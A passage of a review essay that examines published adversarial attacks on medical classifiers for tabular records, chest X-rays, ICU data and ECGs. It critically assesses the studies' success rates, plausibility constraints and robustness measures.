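Checks also miss some implausible records. Röchner and Rothlauf tested two anomaly detectors, which look for unusual records without written rules. The detectors found 22% and 26% of the records that the specialists had judged implausible, but these percentages are rough because the random sample contained only about 24 such records.

### Attacks that ignore the rules and attacks that obey them

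The claim that most published attacks ignore some relevant rule is well supported, at least for tabular data. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data in medicine and other fields. Of these, 33 kept fixed attributes unchanged, 38 respected value ranges and data types, and 28 preserved links between values. Only 13 did all three. Eleven considered whether the altered record would look realistic to a person, and six considered whether its correct label had stayed the same.

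Attacks that take the rules into account might still succeed. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on loan applications and network traffic, where the rules are easier to state than in medicine. A loan's monthly instalment, for instance, is calculated from its amount, interest rate and term, much as kidney function is estimated from creatinine. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled a neural network on 22% of 4,000 loan applications and on all 389 records of malicious traffic, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules. The researchers then tried to repair the records with a mathematical solver. The repaired traffic records were all valid, but none still fooled the model.

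The results so far are what the critics would predict. But when Simonetto and colleagues searched for records that were both valid and misclassified, they succeeded on 97% of the loan applications and all of the traffic records. Against random forests, which combine many decision trees, the search succeeded on 5% to 42% of records, depending on the dataset. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), combine this kind of search with gradient steps.

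Nishad and colleagues found a similar gap. On network traffic from medical devices, projected gradient descent produced valid, successful attacks on 12.6% of records, compared with 97.8% for their constraint-aware method. Even a single universal perturbation, which has to keep every record valid, worked on 75.4% of new records. Neither team used patients' results, and the rules for network packets may be looser or tighter than those for blood tests. Still, both teams' experiments show that a low success rate for an attack that ignores the rules is weak evidence of safety.

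To judge whether an altered table would escape notice, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, propose seven properties:

- Proximity is the distance between the original record and the altered one.
- Sparsity is the number of values that the attack changed.
- Deviation is the size of the change relative to how the values normally vary together.
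- Sensitivity divides each change by that value's standard deviation, so that changes to values that normally vary little count for more.
- Immutability means that fixed attributes stay as they were.
- Feasibility means that every value stays within its practical range.
- Feature interdependency means that linked values still agree.

The first four have formulas, while the last three require knowledge of the subject. Correlations don't give a yes-or-no rule for a single patient, so it is useful to measure deviation from them. Liu limits how far a correlation coefficient may move from its expected value, but a coefficient describes a group of patients. He and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which can be calculated for a single record. Suppose haemoglobin and haematocrit have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of about 1.0, whereas raising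 one and lowering the other by the same amount gives about 4.5. An ordinary perturbation budget treats the two changes as equal.

He and colleagues ran five standard attacks and found violations of all three properties that require subject knowledge. On a diabetes dataset with eight measurements per patient, the successful attacks typically changed seven or eight. Two attacks raised one patient's body mass index from about 30, one to 59.85 and the other to 67.10. The researchers call these values unrealistic, but a few people do have them, so "rare" is more accurate. In the clearest violation, from a dataset of criminal records, an attack changed a man's age from 80 to 18 and his race from white to Native American but left him in the age group "greater than 45".

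Some researchers doubt that realism should matter so much. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite the argument that a threat is real whenever the attacker gets the desired answer from a valid record, even if the correct label for that record has changed. This is persuasive for fraud, since the insurer loses the same money whether or not the label has changed, but less so as a criticism of the classifier, which may be correctly labeling a forged finding.

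### Chest X-rays

Images have fewer explicit rules, and no equation links neighbouring pixels, so critics have to argue from what a real X-ray looks like. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* that a numerically small change isn't necessarily plausible, because gradient attacks can add fine patterns unrelated to anatomy or to how the machine takes the picture.

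They therefore attacked through an image generator, Stable Diffusion. The generator adds noise to an X-ray and then reconstructs it, guided by a short text with one adjustable word. The attack tunes only the part of the system that interprets the text, until the reconstructed image fools the classifier. This reduced the classifiers' AUC to between 0.39 and 0.56 for a single disease, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for several diseases at once, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians still read 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the others as they had read the originals, so requiring a believable picture didn't stop the attack. In the remaining quarter of the images with several diseases, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, in which case it forged findings. An image can also look normal by the generator's standard and still be anatomically impossible.

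*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on whether the tests make medical sense than on whether the images are plausible. It reviews 16 studies, each using only one chest X-ray dataset, and makes four main criticisms.

Nine of the studies used only two classes, although a chest X-ray often shows several diseases. If a patient has both pneumonia and fluid around the lung, an attack that moves the model's top answer from one to the other hasn't produced a false diagnosis. Specialists also disagree about the labels, so a prediction that one doctor counts as an error may match another doctor's reading. Only five studies tested an attacker without full access to the model, and Ghamizi and colleagues consider full access unrealistic for a particular hospital. The studies also count all errors equally, although confusing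 two diseases does less harm when they need the same treatment.

Their own tests covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. To allow for several diseases per image, they compared the model's k most probable diseases with the k most probable true labels and calculated the share that matched. They ran projected gradient descent for 25 steps with a budget of 1/255. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the model trained on NIH data scored 13.8% for k = 1, and the one trained on another collection, CheXpert, scored 1.6%. For k = 3, the NIH model scored 21.4% and dropped to fourth of the six models with the same architecture, while the model trained on the Spanish PadChest collection led with 34.9%. The test images mattered just as much, with the NIH model scoring 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images for k = 1.

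Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of a 100% success rate were far from true. Their evidence that results vary between models and datasets is convincing, and it is a good reason to distrust any single figure. Their evidence that some models resist attack is weaker. The paper gives no top-1 scores for unaltered images, so it is hard to tell how much of the error the attack caused. The CheXpert model scored slightly lower under attacks transferred from other models (1.3% to 1.4%) than under the attack built against it (1.6%). We would expect the reverse if the score mainly measured the attack's effect. The scoring may be part of the problem. An image with one labelled disease has no true second or third label, so the top-3 score partly depends on how the program breaks ties.

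They also designed an attack to cause dangerous mistakes by pushing the model towards diseases that rarely occur with its original top answer, such as pneumothorax for a patient with infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). This attack did more damage than the ordinary one, and reduced the NIH model's top-1 score from 13.8% to 2.7%. Taking medical knowledge into account made the classifiers look worse. But rarity is only a rough substitute for harm, because two diseases that seldom occur together may still need the same treatment.

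## The view that the attacks chiefly reveal sensitivity to measurement error

A third group of researchers is less interested in attackers than in using attacks to find which measurements a model depends on too heavily. If a small change to one laboratory value turns a prediction of survival into a prediction of death, an accidental laboratory error might do the same, and a hospital would want to know which value it was.

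Paschali and colleagues used their attacks in much the same way. They accepted that the altered images may never occur naturally, but pointed out that attacks cost much less than collecting and labelling a more varied set of images.

### Fragile entries in intensive-care records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each record is a grid of 19 measurements over 48 hours, or 912 numbers. Six of the measurements are vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 are laboratory values. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a series step by step and carries information forward, to predict these deaths. It reached an AUC of 0.91 and identified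 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died.

An ordinary gradient attack would change nearly all 912 numbers slightly. Sun and colleagues wanted to change only a few, partly because changes throughout a record could create the pattern of a disease the patient doesn't have. Their attack looks for the altered record X′ that minimises

max( Z_old(X′) − Z_new(X′), 0 ) + λ · Σ |X′ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|

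Here X is the original record, and Z_old and Z_new are the network's scores for its original answer and the attack's target answer. The first term drops to zero once Z_new reaches Z_old. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute changes to all entries, and λ sets its weight. A penalty on squared changes would add almost nothing for tiny changes, which would spread them over the whole record. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the change, so most entries stay exactly as they were.

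The researchers attacked only the records of patients whose outcome the model had predicted correctly. For more than half of the patients it had predicted would survive, they could change the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the entries, or roughly 27 numbers, each by less than 0.15 of its scaled range. Changing a prediction of death to one of survival was harder.

Whether a change of 0.15 is as small as a measurement error depends on the scale. Sun and colleagues replaced outliers and then rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. If the middle half of the sodium results lay between 136 and 142 millimoles per litre, their outlier rule would keep values from 127 to 151, and 0.15 of that range is 3.6 millimoles per litre. Two laboratory tests of the same blood normally differ by much less than that. But the average change was below 0.02, or about 0.5 millimoles per litre in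 this example, which is easily within laboratory error.

A more basic difficulty with this view is that hospitals don't test blood every hour, so the researchers must have filled in many of the laboratory entries, mostly with the patient's own average. An error in a real blood test would shift the measured entry and the filled-in ones together, but the attack can change a single filled-in entry, which doesn't correspond to an error in any test.

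### The susceptibility score

To compare measurements across patients, Sun and colleagues defined a susceptibility score for measurement j at hour i:

Sᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ

Mᵢⱼ is the largest change the attack made to entry (i, j) in any patient, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of patients in whom it changed that entry. If the attack altered the last sodium value in 10% of patients, and by at most 0.3, that entry would score 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A measurement's total score is the sum of its entries' scores over all 48 hours.

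| Rank | From survival to death | Score | From death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH and albumin | 0.54 |

These are averages over five test groups. When attacks change the prediction from survival to death, the top three variables differ by less than the typical variation between groups, so their order means little. In the other direction, creatinine and sodium lead more clearly.

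The attacks can also show how a model uses a measurement. In the two patients that Sun and colleagues discuss, overstating sodium several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while overstating it in the final hour pushed it towards predicting death. Both effects are what we would expect if the model treats rising sodium as a bad sign.

The score is harder to interpret because multiplying Mᵢⱼ by Pᵢⱼ mixes a sign of resistance with a sign of weakness. A large Mᵢⱼ can mean that one patient's prediction was difficult to flip, and Sun and colleagues read large changes as a sign that the model was certain. A high score also does not prove that the model depends too heavily on a measurement. Creatinine and lactate rise when organs fail, so a good model for predicting death should respond to them.

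*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) has the same problem. It audits a sepsis treatment model by adding random noise to creatinine alone and measuring how much the recommended treatment changes. The audit treats a small change as sound because it classes creatinine as non-critical. But doctors use creatinine to grade organ failure in sepsis, so a model whose recommendations didn't depend on it wouldn't clearly be better.

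Sun and colleagues' attack did not keep pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide consistent with the blood-gas equation. The L1 penalty probably makes this worse, since changing one of the three alone incurs a smaller penalty than changing two to match. This is a less serious fault in a test of measurement error than it would be in a test of fraud, because a faulty sensor can also produce numbers that no patient could have. But blood-gas machines usually measure pH and carbon dioxide and calculate bicarbonate from them, so an error in carbon dioxide would shift the bicarbonate too, and the attack does not follow this pattern either.

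### Worst-case and random error

A change chosen to make a classifier fail may not tell us much about how it handles ordinary measurement errors. If 27 entries in a record each had an independent error, equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all 27 would match the directions of the attack's changes is about 1 in 134 million.

Worst-case robustness describes whether any change within the budget can make the model wrong. For a single patient the answer is yes or no. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model stays right when the change is random:

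R(x) = Pr( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from D

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer for the disturbed input, y is the correct answer, and D is the distribution of how often each disturbance within the budget occurs. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough.

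Worst-case robustness and robustness to random error can differ greatly. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 pixels, a patient whose score starts at −0.4 has no worst-case robustness, but a random disturbance would have to be 40 times its typical strength to change the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured this difference in a network that classifies small everyday photographs. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network kept 99.3% of its correct answers under random noise but 6.3% under projected gradient descent.

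Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest successful attack to change a classifier's answer, where d is the number of inputs, provided the boundary between the classes isn't too curved. That is about three times larger for a panel of ten laboratory values and almost 400 times larger for a retinal photograph with 150,528 numbers. A successful attack on a short laboratory panel is therefore much better evidence of sensitivity to ordinary error than a successful attack on an image.

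Attacks on images still carry some information about random error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both kinds of failure come from the same set of mistakes. For a linear model they give a formula that converts one into the other:

error rate under noise = Φ(−r/σ)

Here r is the straight-line distance from the original input to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each number, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.23 and σ = 0.1, the error rate, Φ(−r/σ), is 1%. Halving the noise reduces it to about two in a million. In the image networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distances they found with attacks were mostly close to the formula's predictions. *PRBench* (2025), a comparison of 229 models, also found that training on attacked inputs generally improves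 robustness to random disturbance, but the reverse doesn't hold.

If no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer, no measurement error within the budget can either. But if some change can, the chance that an ordinary error will alter it may be anywhere from negligible to high, depending on D.

D is rarely known, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues search a family of distributions for the most damaging one. With the same network and budget, their lowest estimate was 86.5%, compared with 99.3% for uniform noise. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed distribution, but even the lowest is far above the 6.3% under attack.

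*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measured the probabilistic robustness of two standard networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The study simulated six ordinary kinds of image degradation, including blur and changes in brightness and staining. The smaller network classified 90.7% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% when the image was out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

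These results show that ordinary faults can do serious damage without an attacker. They don't show how often this happens in a laboratory, because the researchers adapted the faults from general computer vision instead of measuring them on real microscopes. The researchers also call the probabilistic measure more practical than the worst-case one, but they ran no worst-case attack for comparison.

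### An audit of a COVID-19 classifier

An audit from May 2026 infers sensitivity to ordinary errors from sensitivity to deliberately chosen ones. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) concerns software for primary health centres in Nigeria. Gabriel and Yusuf trained DenseNet-121, a common image network, on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 150 more. An attack using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.021 cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. Among patients with normal lungs, accuracy fell from 78% to 42%.

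Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical systems may already be in danger in routine use, because differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission faults change pixels by about as much as an attack does. This doesn't follow, because the attack's budget limits only the size of a change, not its direction. JPEG compression doesn't follow the model's gradient as the attack does, so most of its effects on the score may cancel.

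The audit included no random changes of the same size, but two earlier studies did. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked two COVID-19 classifiers with universal perturbations. On 231 test images, perturbations at 1% of the average image size had fooling rates of 58% to 81%, while random patterns of the same size had rates of 0.4% to 3.9%. The paper defines the fooling rate as the share of wrong answers, but the classifiers already got 6% to 7% of clean images wrong, so the reported rates must count changed answers instead. At 2%, the random patterns had fooling rates of 13% to 22%, which is not negligible.

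Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested DenseNet-121, the network used in the Nigerian audit. On 540 chest X-rays, a universal perturbation changed 71.7% of the network's answers, while a random one changed 4.1%. The audit's classifier had different training data, so its figures could differ, but its fall of 27 percentage points under attack is weak evidence that random noise is dangerous.

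JPEG compression and poor calibration aren't random noise either, and structured faults like these may do more harm than random noise. Gabriel and Yusuf could test this by applying real compression and calibration differences to the clean X-rays, then comparing the number of changed diagnoses with the numbers from an attack and from random noise of equal size. They came close to such a test when they blurred the attacked images to try to remove the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 34.7%, about what guessing would give, but they report no result for blurred clean images. If blur alone has this effect, the classifier is fragile under ordinary conditions, and the attack adds little evidence of that fragility.

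### Measuring the same patient twice

Laboratories record how much their results vary when they repeat a measurement, so the data for a realistic test of laboratory values often exist already. *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature* uses such data to check a five-marker blood test for early pancreatic cancer. For each patient's sample, the researchers simulated 1,000 repeat measurements by shifting every marker at random in proportion to its known variation, then counted how often the score landed on the other side of the threshold. In effect, this estimates probabilistic robustness for each patient, with D taken from the laboratory's data on variation. If the simulation shifts the markers independently, it will miss errors that affect several at once, such as those caused by letting a sample stand too long.

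A similar simulation in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, also for pancreatic cancer, produced an AUC between 0.962 and 0.971 in all 100 simulated data sets. The share of cancers detected varied more, from 89.6% to 96.0%, so measurement error did change the result for some patients.

Researchers can test an image classifier's sensitivity to measurement error by imaging the same patient twice. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* reports almost identical predictions from repeat CT scans of 26 patients, with agreement of 0.966 and 0.984 for two models on a scale where 1 is perfect. But *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* notes that developers rarely make this check, and the results aren't always so good. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, health workers photographed the cervix with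 a phone several times during the same visit. The software gave the first two photographs the same result in 79% of 920 patients. In 23 patients, it classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer or worse.

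## Do attacks survive biological limits? Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage between electrodes on the skin as each heartbeat's electrical signal spreads through the heart muscle. A normal beat starts with a small, rounded P wave, when the upper chambers contract. A tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex follows when the lower chambers contract. A broader T wave appears as they recover. The ST segment, between the spike and the T wave, normally lies almost level with the baseline. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves disappear and the gaps between beats become irregular. A watch records a single lead, or view of the heart, while a standard hospital ECG has 12.

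Cardiologists can judge by eye whether a tracing could have come from a heart, and ordinary gradient attacks usually fail this test. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so after enough steps it has changed most voltages by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The perturbation can then jump between +ε and −ε from one sample to the next, which looks like a square wave added to the heartbeat.

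The same change would be much harder to see in a picture. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) plotted two nearly identical lists of numbers as grey-scale images and as line curves, and the difference was far easier to see in the curves.

A heart can't produce a square wave, but finding one in an ECG doesn't prove tampering, because faulty equipment can put one in a genuine recording. Imhoff and Casey (2021), in *An Unusual ECG Artifact Caused by Faulty Cardiac Monitor Leads*, describe a 74-year-old woman whose ECG showed a regular square wave in every lead because of faulty monitor leads.

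### Smoothing the perturbation during the attack

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, developed an attack without the jumps. They used 8,528 single-lead recordings, lasting from 9 to about 60 seconds, from a public competition in 2017. They attacked a 13-layer network that classified each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. They had trained it on 90% of the recordings, and it reached 88% accuracy on the rest.

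The attack adds a smoothed version of a raw perturbation u to the original tracing x:

x′ = x + (K₁∗u + K₂∗u + K₃∗u + K₄∗u + K₅∗u) / 5

Each K is a Gaussian kernel, a set of weights that follow a bell curve, and K∗u replaces every point of u with a weighted average of that point and its neighbours. The five kernels cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds at 300 samples per second. The weights in each kernel add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation can't exceed the budget for u. Han and colleagues set this budget at 10 microvolts, a tenth of the height of a small square on standard ECG paper.

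Han and colleagues ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on u, the perturbation before smoothing, and included the smoothing in the calculation at each step. Smoothing a finished perturbation would be simpler, but it could remove the parts that fool the network. If u alternates between +10 and −10 from one sample to the next, the averages are close to zero and almost nothing reaches the network. If u stays at +10 for 20 samples or more, the middle of that stretch keeps the full change. With the smoothing included, the gradient for any point of u is an average of the gradients for the neighbouring voltages, which steers the attack towards slow changes that still raise the error.

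The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only changes to "normal", the most dangerous error because of the risk of stroke.

Two doctors, one of them a specialist in heart rhythms, then judged whether the original and altered tracings showed the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs. This is good evidence that the attack exposed errors by the network and didn't forge findings, since the signs doctors use were still there.

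In a second test, the doctors had to pick out the altered tracing in each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary attacks and 62% with smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they call the smoothed tracings indistinguishable from the originals, because the rhythm specialist got 65% right, which someone guessing on 100 pairs would manage less than once in 500 attempts. A doctor in a clinic, however, has no original to compare a tracing with.

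Han and colleagues also found that these attacks don't depend on exact voltages. They added random noise to altered tracings, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The method still produced misclassified tracings for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The smoothing removed much of the added noise, so this test is weaker evidence about noise from a real electrode. Splicing the first part of one altered tracing onto the last part of another also produced misclassified tracings. In the 2020 journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, they advise particular care with tracings that someone may have had an incentive to alter.

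The method also works on 12-lead tracings. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used it against a network trained on PTB-XL, a large public collection of hospital ECGs. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, fell from 0.796 to 0.532. Passing the altered tracings through a median filter before classification raised the score only to 0.541, which makes sense because median filters remove sudden jumps and the perturbation has none. A denoising program designed to protect ECG classifiers lowered the score from 0.532 to 0.384.

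Smoothness is a fairly weak biological limit. For example, the method of Han and colleagues doesn't require a P wave before each spike. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) argues that changing raw voltages often produces implausible waveforms. Its attack instead changes a compressed representation of the tracing, which a decoder trained on real ECGs turns back into a waveform. The result should be closer to what hearts produce, although this depends on how well the decoder has learned.

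### What cardiologists made of the altered tracings

Chen and colleagues attacked a different network trained on the same competition data. They didn't set a perturbation budget. Their program searched for the least noticeable change that produced a chosen wrong answer, and measured noticeability as

variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

where δᵢ is the change to the voltage at sample i. A perturbation that jumps up and down scores high, while one that shifts the whole tracing by the same amount scores zero. A steady upward slope also scores zero, although it would make the baseline drift.

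Across all combinations of original and target class, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of recordings that the network had classified correctly. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the program could keep enlarging the change until it worked. The high success rate is therefore not evidence that this attack is stronger than the one by Han and colleagues, which succeeded on 74%.

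Three cardiologists then classified 12 original tracings and three altered versions of each, in random order. Every cardiologist gave every altered tracing the same class as its original. This was true even of the versions made with an ordinary distance measure, which contained small, consecutive peaks that are almost impossible in a real heart rhythm.

Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the changes fell in the low stretches between spikes, while the cardiologists based their diagnoses on the time from one spike to the next. The cardiologists thought the small disturbances might be instrument noise. An attack may therefore get past a doctor without being biologically plausible, as long as it resembles a common recording fault. But 12 original tracings are too few to show how often a doctor would notice something wrong, and the study tested only rhythm classes. Diagnoses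 that depend on the ST segment or the shape of a wave might be easier to disturb.

### Attacks without the file or the weights

These attacks used full knowledge of the network to change stored voltages. Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who injects electrical interference while a device is recording. Such an attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, and the device filters out very slow drift and mains hum, so the researchers optimised each perturbation over many random time shifts and kept it out of the filtered frequencies. The perturbations fooled the network on 99.64% of attempts, including on other people's recordings of the same class.

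Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, designed two versions of a short perturbation to make a classifier label single heartbeats as abnormal. The attack succeeded much less often on real equipment than in simulation, where the two versions worked on 65.4% and 56.2% of beats. When the researchers fed the perturbations through a cable into a healthy volunteer's ECG, 40 times in each two-minute trial, the classifier labelled only three to five extra beats per trial as abnormal. Without any attack, it already labelled about 12 of the volunteer's roughly 150 normal beats as premature, which is more errors than the attack added. The perturbations were also large, at 19% and 40% of the height of a beat, and Ono and colleagues concede that they would make a specialist suspicious.

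An attacker who sees only the network's answers also has a harder task. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli, in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, started from a real tracing of the wrong class and moved it step by step towards the original, checking each time that the network still gave the wrong answer. With 2,500 queries, the typical result looked visibly different from the original side by side. With 15,000 queries, the median distance from the original was less than half as large (19.7 instead of 42.8), and a reader might dismiss the remaining difference as noise. No cardiologist judged these tracings. The attack used well over the thousand or so queries that NIST considers typical of recent methods, and a hospital or manufacturer could probably detect that many.

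### One perturbation for every patient

The attacks by Han and colleagues need a new calculation for each recording. A universal perturbation would avoid this. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) found that changes of about 10 microvolts are too small to work on everyone, because heartbeats vary so much between patients. They therefore allowed changes 10 to 20 times as large and tried to make them look biological.

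Their constraints let the perturbation change the six limb leads and the first chest lead (V1) by at most 0.1 millivolts, and the other chest leads (V2 to V6) by at most 0.2 millivolts. Its energy must lie below 15 hertz (cycles per second), and it must be smooth over windows of 50 milliseconds.

As a baseline, Jia and Liao computed a universal perturbation with an existing method, DeepFool, and applied the limits afterwards. SCAR applies them at every step:

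v ← Π( v + α · g′ / ‖g′‖ )

Here v is the universal perturbation, and g′ is the loss gradient summed over many patients, then low-pass filtered and smoothed. Dividing g′ by its length ‖g′‖ gives every step the same size α, and Π clips each lead to its limit. Filtering only after the search can destroy an attack that relies on fast changes. Similarly, Simonetto and colleagues found that their network-traffic attacks stopped working once a solver had made the records valid. Filtering at each step avoids this problem because the attack is never built on changes that the filter would remove.

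| Target | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Source network, PTB-XL | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| ResNet, PTB-XL | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Hybrid network, PTB-XL | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018 data | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing data | 31.12% | 35.38% |

Jia and Liao call these figures fooling rates, a term that normally means the share of all tracings on which the model's answer changes. The hybrid network combines convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, with a transformer, the design behind large language models.

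Jia and Liao conclude that building the limits into the search makes the attack transfer better, but SCAR has a large advantage on only one network. On the source network, filtering afterwards barely weakened the baseline, DeepFool, and the two methods differ by about two percentage points. On the hybrid, filtered DeepFool did better than SCAR. DeepFool also differs from SCAR in how it computes the perturbation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the filter is applied. A fairer test would run SCAR's search without the limits and filter the result.

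The results support the claim that smoothness and frequency limits don't stop a universal attack when the attacker has the network. SCAR also fooled ResNet more than half the time, but on the hybrid network and the two other datasets both methods failed more than half the time. A success rate of about 30% on other hospitals' data would make the attack unreliable for fraud.

These limits may also describe biology poorly. A real QRS complex contains frequencies well above 15 hertz, so the limit rules out changes that a heart can produce. A patient's movement causes disturbances of about 1 to 10 hertz, so a perturbation can satisfy the limit without resembling a heartbeat.

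A stricter rule comes from physics. The six limb leads all derive from electrodes on three limbs, so any two of them determine the other four. The voltage in lead II, for example, must equal the sum of leads I and III at every moment. SCAR limits each lead separately and has no step that preserves these equations. If it raised leads I and III by 0.1 millivolts each and lowered lead II by 0.1, lead II would differ from the sum by 0.3 millivolts, and a simple program could detect the mismatch without any information about the attack. An attacker could add the equations to the search, as in the blood-gas example, but these experiments don't show how much that would lower the attack's success rate.

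### A perturbation that may imitate a heart attack

Jia and Liao didn't choose a target diagnosis, yet 90.2% of SCAR's successful attacks produced the same one, myocardial infarction (heart attack). They attribute this to the perturbation raising the ST segment. In some heart attacks, injured muscle makes this segment rise above the baseline, which doctors treat as an emergency. Once the limits rule out fast changes, imitating ST elevation may be the easiest way to raise the network's error.

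The size of the perturbation makes this believable. Under the usual criteria, a rise of 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads suggests a heart attack, although leads V2 and V3 need about 0.2 millivolts in men aged 40 or older. SCAR's limits are almost exactly these values, so its perturbations can be as large as the whole sign of the disease. Han and colleagues allowed perturbations at most a tenth as large.

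If a cardiologist would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered tracing, the attack has forged a finding, and the network has classified the tracing correctly. Jia and Liao partly accept this, calling their method "semantic morphological forgery", but they still count these cases as successful attacks and as evidence that the network relies too much on local features. However, ST elevation is a local feature, and a network that ignored it would miss real heart attacks.

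SCAR also may not forge ST elevation consistently, because its perturbation is the same for every patient, while heartbeats start at different moments and come at different rates. A bump that falls on one patient's ST segment may fall on another's P wave or between two beats. Jia and Liao show ST elevation in an example but describe no step that aligns the perturbation with the heartbeat. A diagnosis of heart attack doesn't show that the altered tracing has ST elevation, because PTB-XL puts old heart attacks in the same class as new ones, and old ones often show no ST elevation.

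Asking cardiologists to diagnose the altered tracings without seeing the originals would help to separate the possibilities. If they diagnosed a heart attack, that would mean the finding had been forged, and if they called the tracing normal, that would mean the network had made an error. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists confirmed that changes below 0.2 millivolts look like plausible disease, but they don't say how many cardiologists took part or how many tracings they read. Such a test could be small. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists tried to separate real tracings from computer-generated ones in a mixed set of 50. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about what guessing would give.

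Jia and Liao report that when SCAR's limit is 5 hertz instead of 15, the altered tracing looks the same as the original. A successful attack at 5 hertz would be much better evidence that the network made an error, but they give no success rate for it.

The same question about forgery applies to the defence results. Jia and Liao used adversarial training, retraining the network on attacked tracings with their original labels. After training on ordinary gradient attacks, the network resisted SCAR on 90.2% of tracings (this matches the share of heart-attack diagnoses, apparently by coincidence). After training on SCAR alone, it resisted only 2.98% of ordinary attacks. After training on a mixture of both, it again resisted SCAR on 90.2% of tracings and classified 71.2% of unaltered tracings correctly.

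A network that is right on 71.2% of clean tracings can hardly be right on 90.2% of attacked ones. The 90.2% must therefore measure something else, probably how often the network's answer stays the same under attack, even if that answer is wrong. Training on attacked tracings may also make the network miss real heart attacks. If SCAR really adds convincing ST elevation to healthy tracings, labeling them "normal" trains the network to ignore a sign of heart attack. Jia and Liao report overall accuracy but not how many real heart attacks the retrained network still detects. If it still detects nearly all of them, SCAR's pattern must differ from real ST elevation in some way that the network can learn.

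### Brain waves

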